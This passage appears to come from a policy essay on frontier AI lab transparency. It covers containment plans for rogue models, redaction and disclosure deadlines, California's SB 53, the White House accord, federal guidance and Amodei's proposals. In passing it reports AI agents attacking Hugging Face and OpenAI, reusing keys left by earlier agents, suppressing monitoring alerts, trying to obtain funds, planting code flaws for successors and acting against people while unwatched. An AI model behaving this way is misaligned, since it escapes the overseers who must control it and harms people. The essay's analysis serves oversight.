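Reports tied to releases can also leave out models that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, revealed "Model 2", which the company uses internally and doesn't plan to release. Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of a set of past problems from Anthropic's own research, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. These figures are directly relevant to the warnings about self-improvement.

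OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the list of failures is its account of the July attack. The account is far more detailed than anything in Anthropic's report, but it covers only that event and is not a regular assessment of everything OpenAI does.

### Missing plans for containing a rogue model

In August TechCrunch reported that the labs had no public plans for containing a rogue model. A containment plan, unlike a prevention plan, would set out who can order a shutdown, how staff would find any copies of the model, which passwords they would replace, and whom they would warn outside the company. OpenAI needed the password step on 19 July, when agents got back into its systems with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

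Anthropic argues in its risk report that its staff would probably detect a model that had escaped or was running secretly inside the company, and could then limit the harm. It also considers the danger that a model plants hidden flaws in code to help its successors. The company believes a remedy for this "should be possible" and says it would spend what was necessary. Mowshowitz wants to know when Anthropic would have to act and what it would do. He also rejects its argument that it could limit the harm once a model had escaped.

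A lab may have an unpublished plan for handling a rogue model, and it has good reason not to publish all of it, since a model could read it too. Large American banks, which must write plans for their own collapse, give regulators a full version and publish a shorter one. A lab could likewise tell the public who has the authority to shut a model down and when staff last rehearsed the plan, and show the rest to a regulator.

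### Reasons for secrecy

Labs have several legitimate reasons to keep information from the public, but few of them apply to a trusted outsider who has agreed to keep it confidential.

| Reason | Does it justify silence towards the public? | Towards a vetted outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that nobody has fixed | Yes, until there is a fix | No |
| Instructions that imitators could use | Yes for working prompts and attack code | No |
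| Victims' privacy | Yes for names and personal data | Only for personal data the outsider doesn't need |
| Trade secrets | Sometimes | No, unless the outsider has ties to a competitor |
| Legal exposure | Rarely | Sometimes, for lawyers' advice |
| Keeping weaknesses out of training data | Yes | No, if the outsider keeps them offline |

Legal exposure is a difficult obstacle to disclosure. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may lose the right to withhold that advice from an opponent in court. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI told the state's investigators about many incidents that it had not made public, and the state now holds that against it. Other labs' lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to keep a list of incidents. Airlines have less to fear from helping crash investigators because American law bars the use of official plane-crash reports in lawsuits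 for damages, but AI labs have no equivalent protection.

Labs withhold some information for no obvious reason. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a letter listing questions about Anthropic's summer incidents that the company had not fully answered. One was what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and disclosing that would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Another was how an Anthropic model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding. The answer would be valuable evidence about Aguirre's scenario, in which a model has to pay for its own computing power. Anthropic might reasonably withhold the method from the public, but not from Congress.

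### Secrets with a deadline

Security professionals have long used a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so people can install it. Otherwise, the team publishes at the deadline. Anthropic accepted a deadline of its own when it published hashes of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

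Labs could treat many of their redactions in the same way. If a lab discovered on 1 September that agents could switch off its monitoring, it would tell its outside reviewers immediately, start on a repair, and publish the details by 30 November. Readers of the next risk report could then check whether the lab had published what it redacted from the last one.

The method works for faults that someone can repair, but not for trade secrets, which stay valuable indefinitely, or for a model's general tendency to break rules, which nobody knows how to fix in 90 days.

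A bigger obstacle is that the deadline works only if the person who found the flaw doesn't work for the company that has to fix it, and can publish without permission. A lab that finds a weakness in its own monitoring also has to fix it, so it can keep extending the deadline. An outside evaluator could look for weaknesses instead, but would need a right to publish. METR did not have that right at OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from METR's report.

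### Rules, promises and proposals

| Measure | Main duties | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes |
| White House Accord | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | No |
| White House review of new models | Give the government up to 30 days to test hacking ability | Before release | No |
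| October guidance from US agencies | Secure test environments, use independent auditors, write shutdown policies | None | No |
| Amodei's November proposals | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed | None until Congress acts | Not yet law |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that lawmakers increasingly rely on these documents. If a company redacts its framework, the law requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents, so its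 risk report is not a legal filing.

The reporting duty is narrow. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the false police tip injured anyone. The incident in which OpenAI agents suppressed monitoring alerts comes closer to meeting the definition.

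The public will also see little of what companies report, because SB 53 keeps the reports confidential and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Outsiders could learn roughly how many serious incidents there were, but could not check any of them. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful for judging warnings. In principle it covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, though it exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

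The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

An auditor with enough access could verify many claims that readers of the risk report have to take on trust, such as whether monitoring covers the traffic that a lab says it covers. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer in 2025 that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Auditors would change that if they could publish negative findings. They could not determine whether Amodei's forecast is right, but they could check some of the assumptions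 behind it, including how fast models are improving inside the labs.

The government has been secretive about its own arrangements. At a closed meeting in August, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary system that lets officials examine new models before release. The Center for AI Safety reports that officials would have up to 30 days to review a model's hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the rules. Without the rules, outsiders can't tell which models the government should have tested or whether it tested them.

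The October guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre for AI standards is public and much more specific. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing AI tests. Several recommendations read like responses to OpenAI's mistakes. The agencies say testers should search their systems for hidden ways back in and for unauthorised messages between agents. They also say executives should decide whether to restart a halted project only after hearing about the risks, which did not happen when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

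The agencies also warn labs not to rely solely on AI systems to control other AI systems. Painter told Congress that this had become normal practice because there are too many records for people to read. Anthropic, for example, does only 50 manual reviews a week. The guidance isn't binding, but an auditor could use it as a checklist, and a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

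Both the accord and the guidance leave open who should do the audits. Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the labs don't hire established incident-response firms. Investigating something like the July attack takes both METR's understanding of how models behave in training and tests, which an incident-response firm may lack, and the firm's knowledge of how to preserve evidence and trace an intruder.

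### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei outlined five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in labs, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and a way to govern the overall pace of development. Under the speed limits, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block dangerous training.

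Embedded evaluators would help outsiders most because, with an employee's access, they can see the company's daily work and not only what it prepares for a scheduled audit. They could read the redacted pages, find out whether six hidden caveats make the other security claims meaningless, and notice an incident that staff had decided not to count. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. It will be more useful if the evaluators can publish their disagreements with the company and Anthropic can't end the arrangement in response.

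The waiting period would be easier to verify than most safety promises. An evaluator would need two dates from the lab's records, when the model was ready and when researchers first used it to develop its successor. Deciding which models are "much stronger" would be the hard part, because a lab could avoid the wait by calling each improvement small.

To block training, officials would need evidence that a model would be dangerous before it existed. They would have to rely on forecasts from the company that wanted to train it, or on evaluators who had observed the company's earlier models.

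### The refusal to give British testers Mythos 5.1

Although Anthropic supports outside testing, MacInnes reports in *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* that in September the company refused to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before its release. MacInnes gives no explanation from Anthropic.

One possible reason is the US order in June that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, but AISI was running Mythos 5 by late July, so the order had not shut it out permanently. Anthropic might also have lost confidence in AISI after those July tests, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people while nobody was watching. That would be a fair reason to demand a sealed test environment, but not to refuse testing altogether, especially since, on Mowshowitz's reading of the risk report, AISI has been much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding ways around the company's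 safeguards.

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5 in the company's simulation of the attack on PyPI. Because of the refusal, AISI could not look for the same improvement in its own tests before customers received the model. AISI depends on the labs' cooperation for access before release, and none of the American measures would require Anthropic to grant it.
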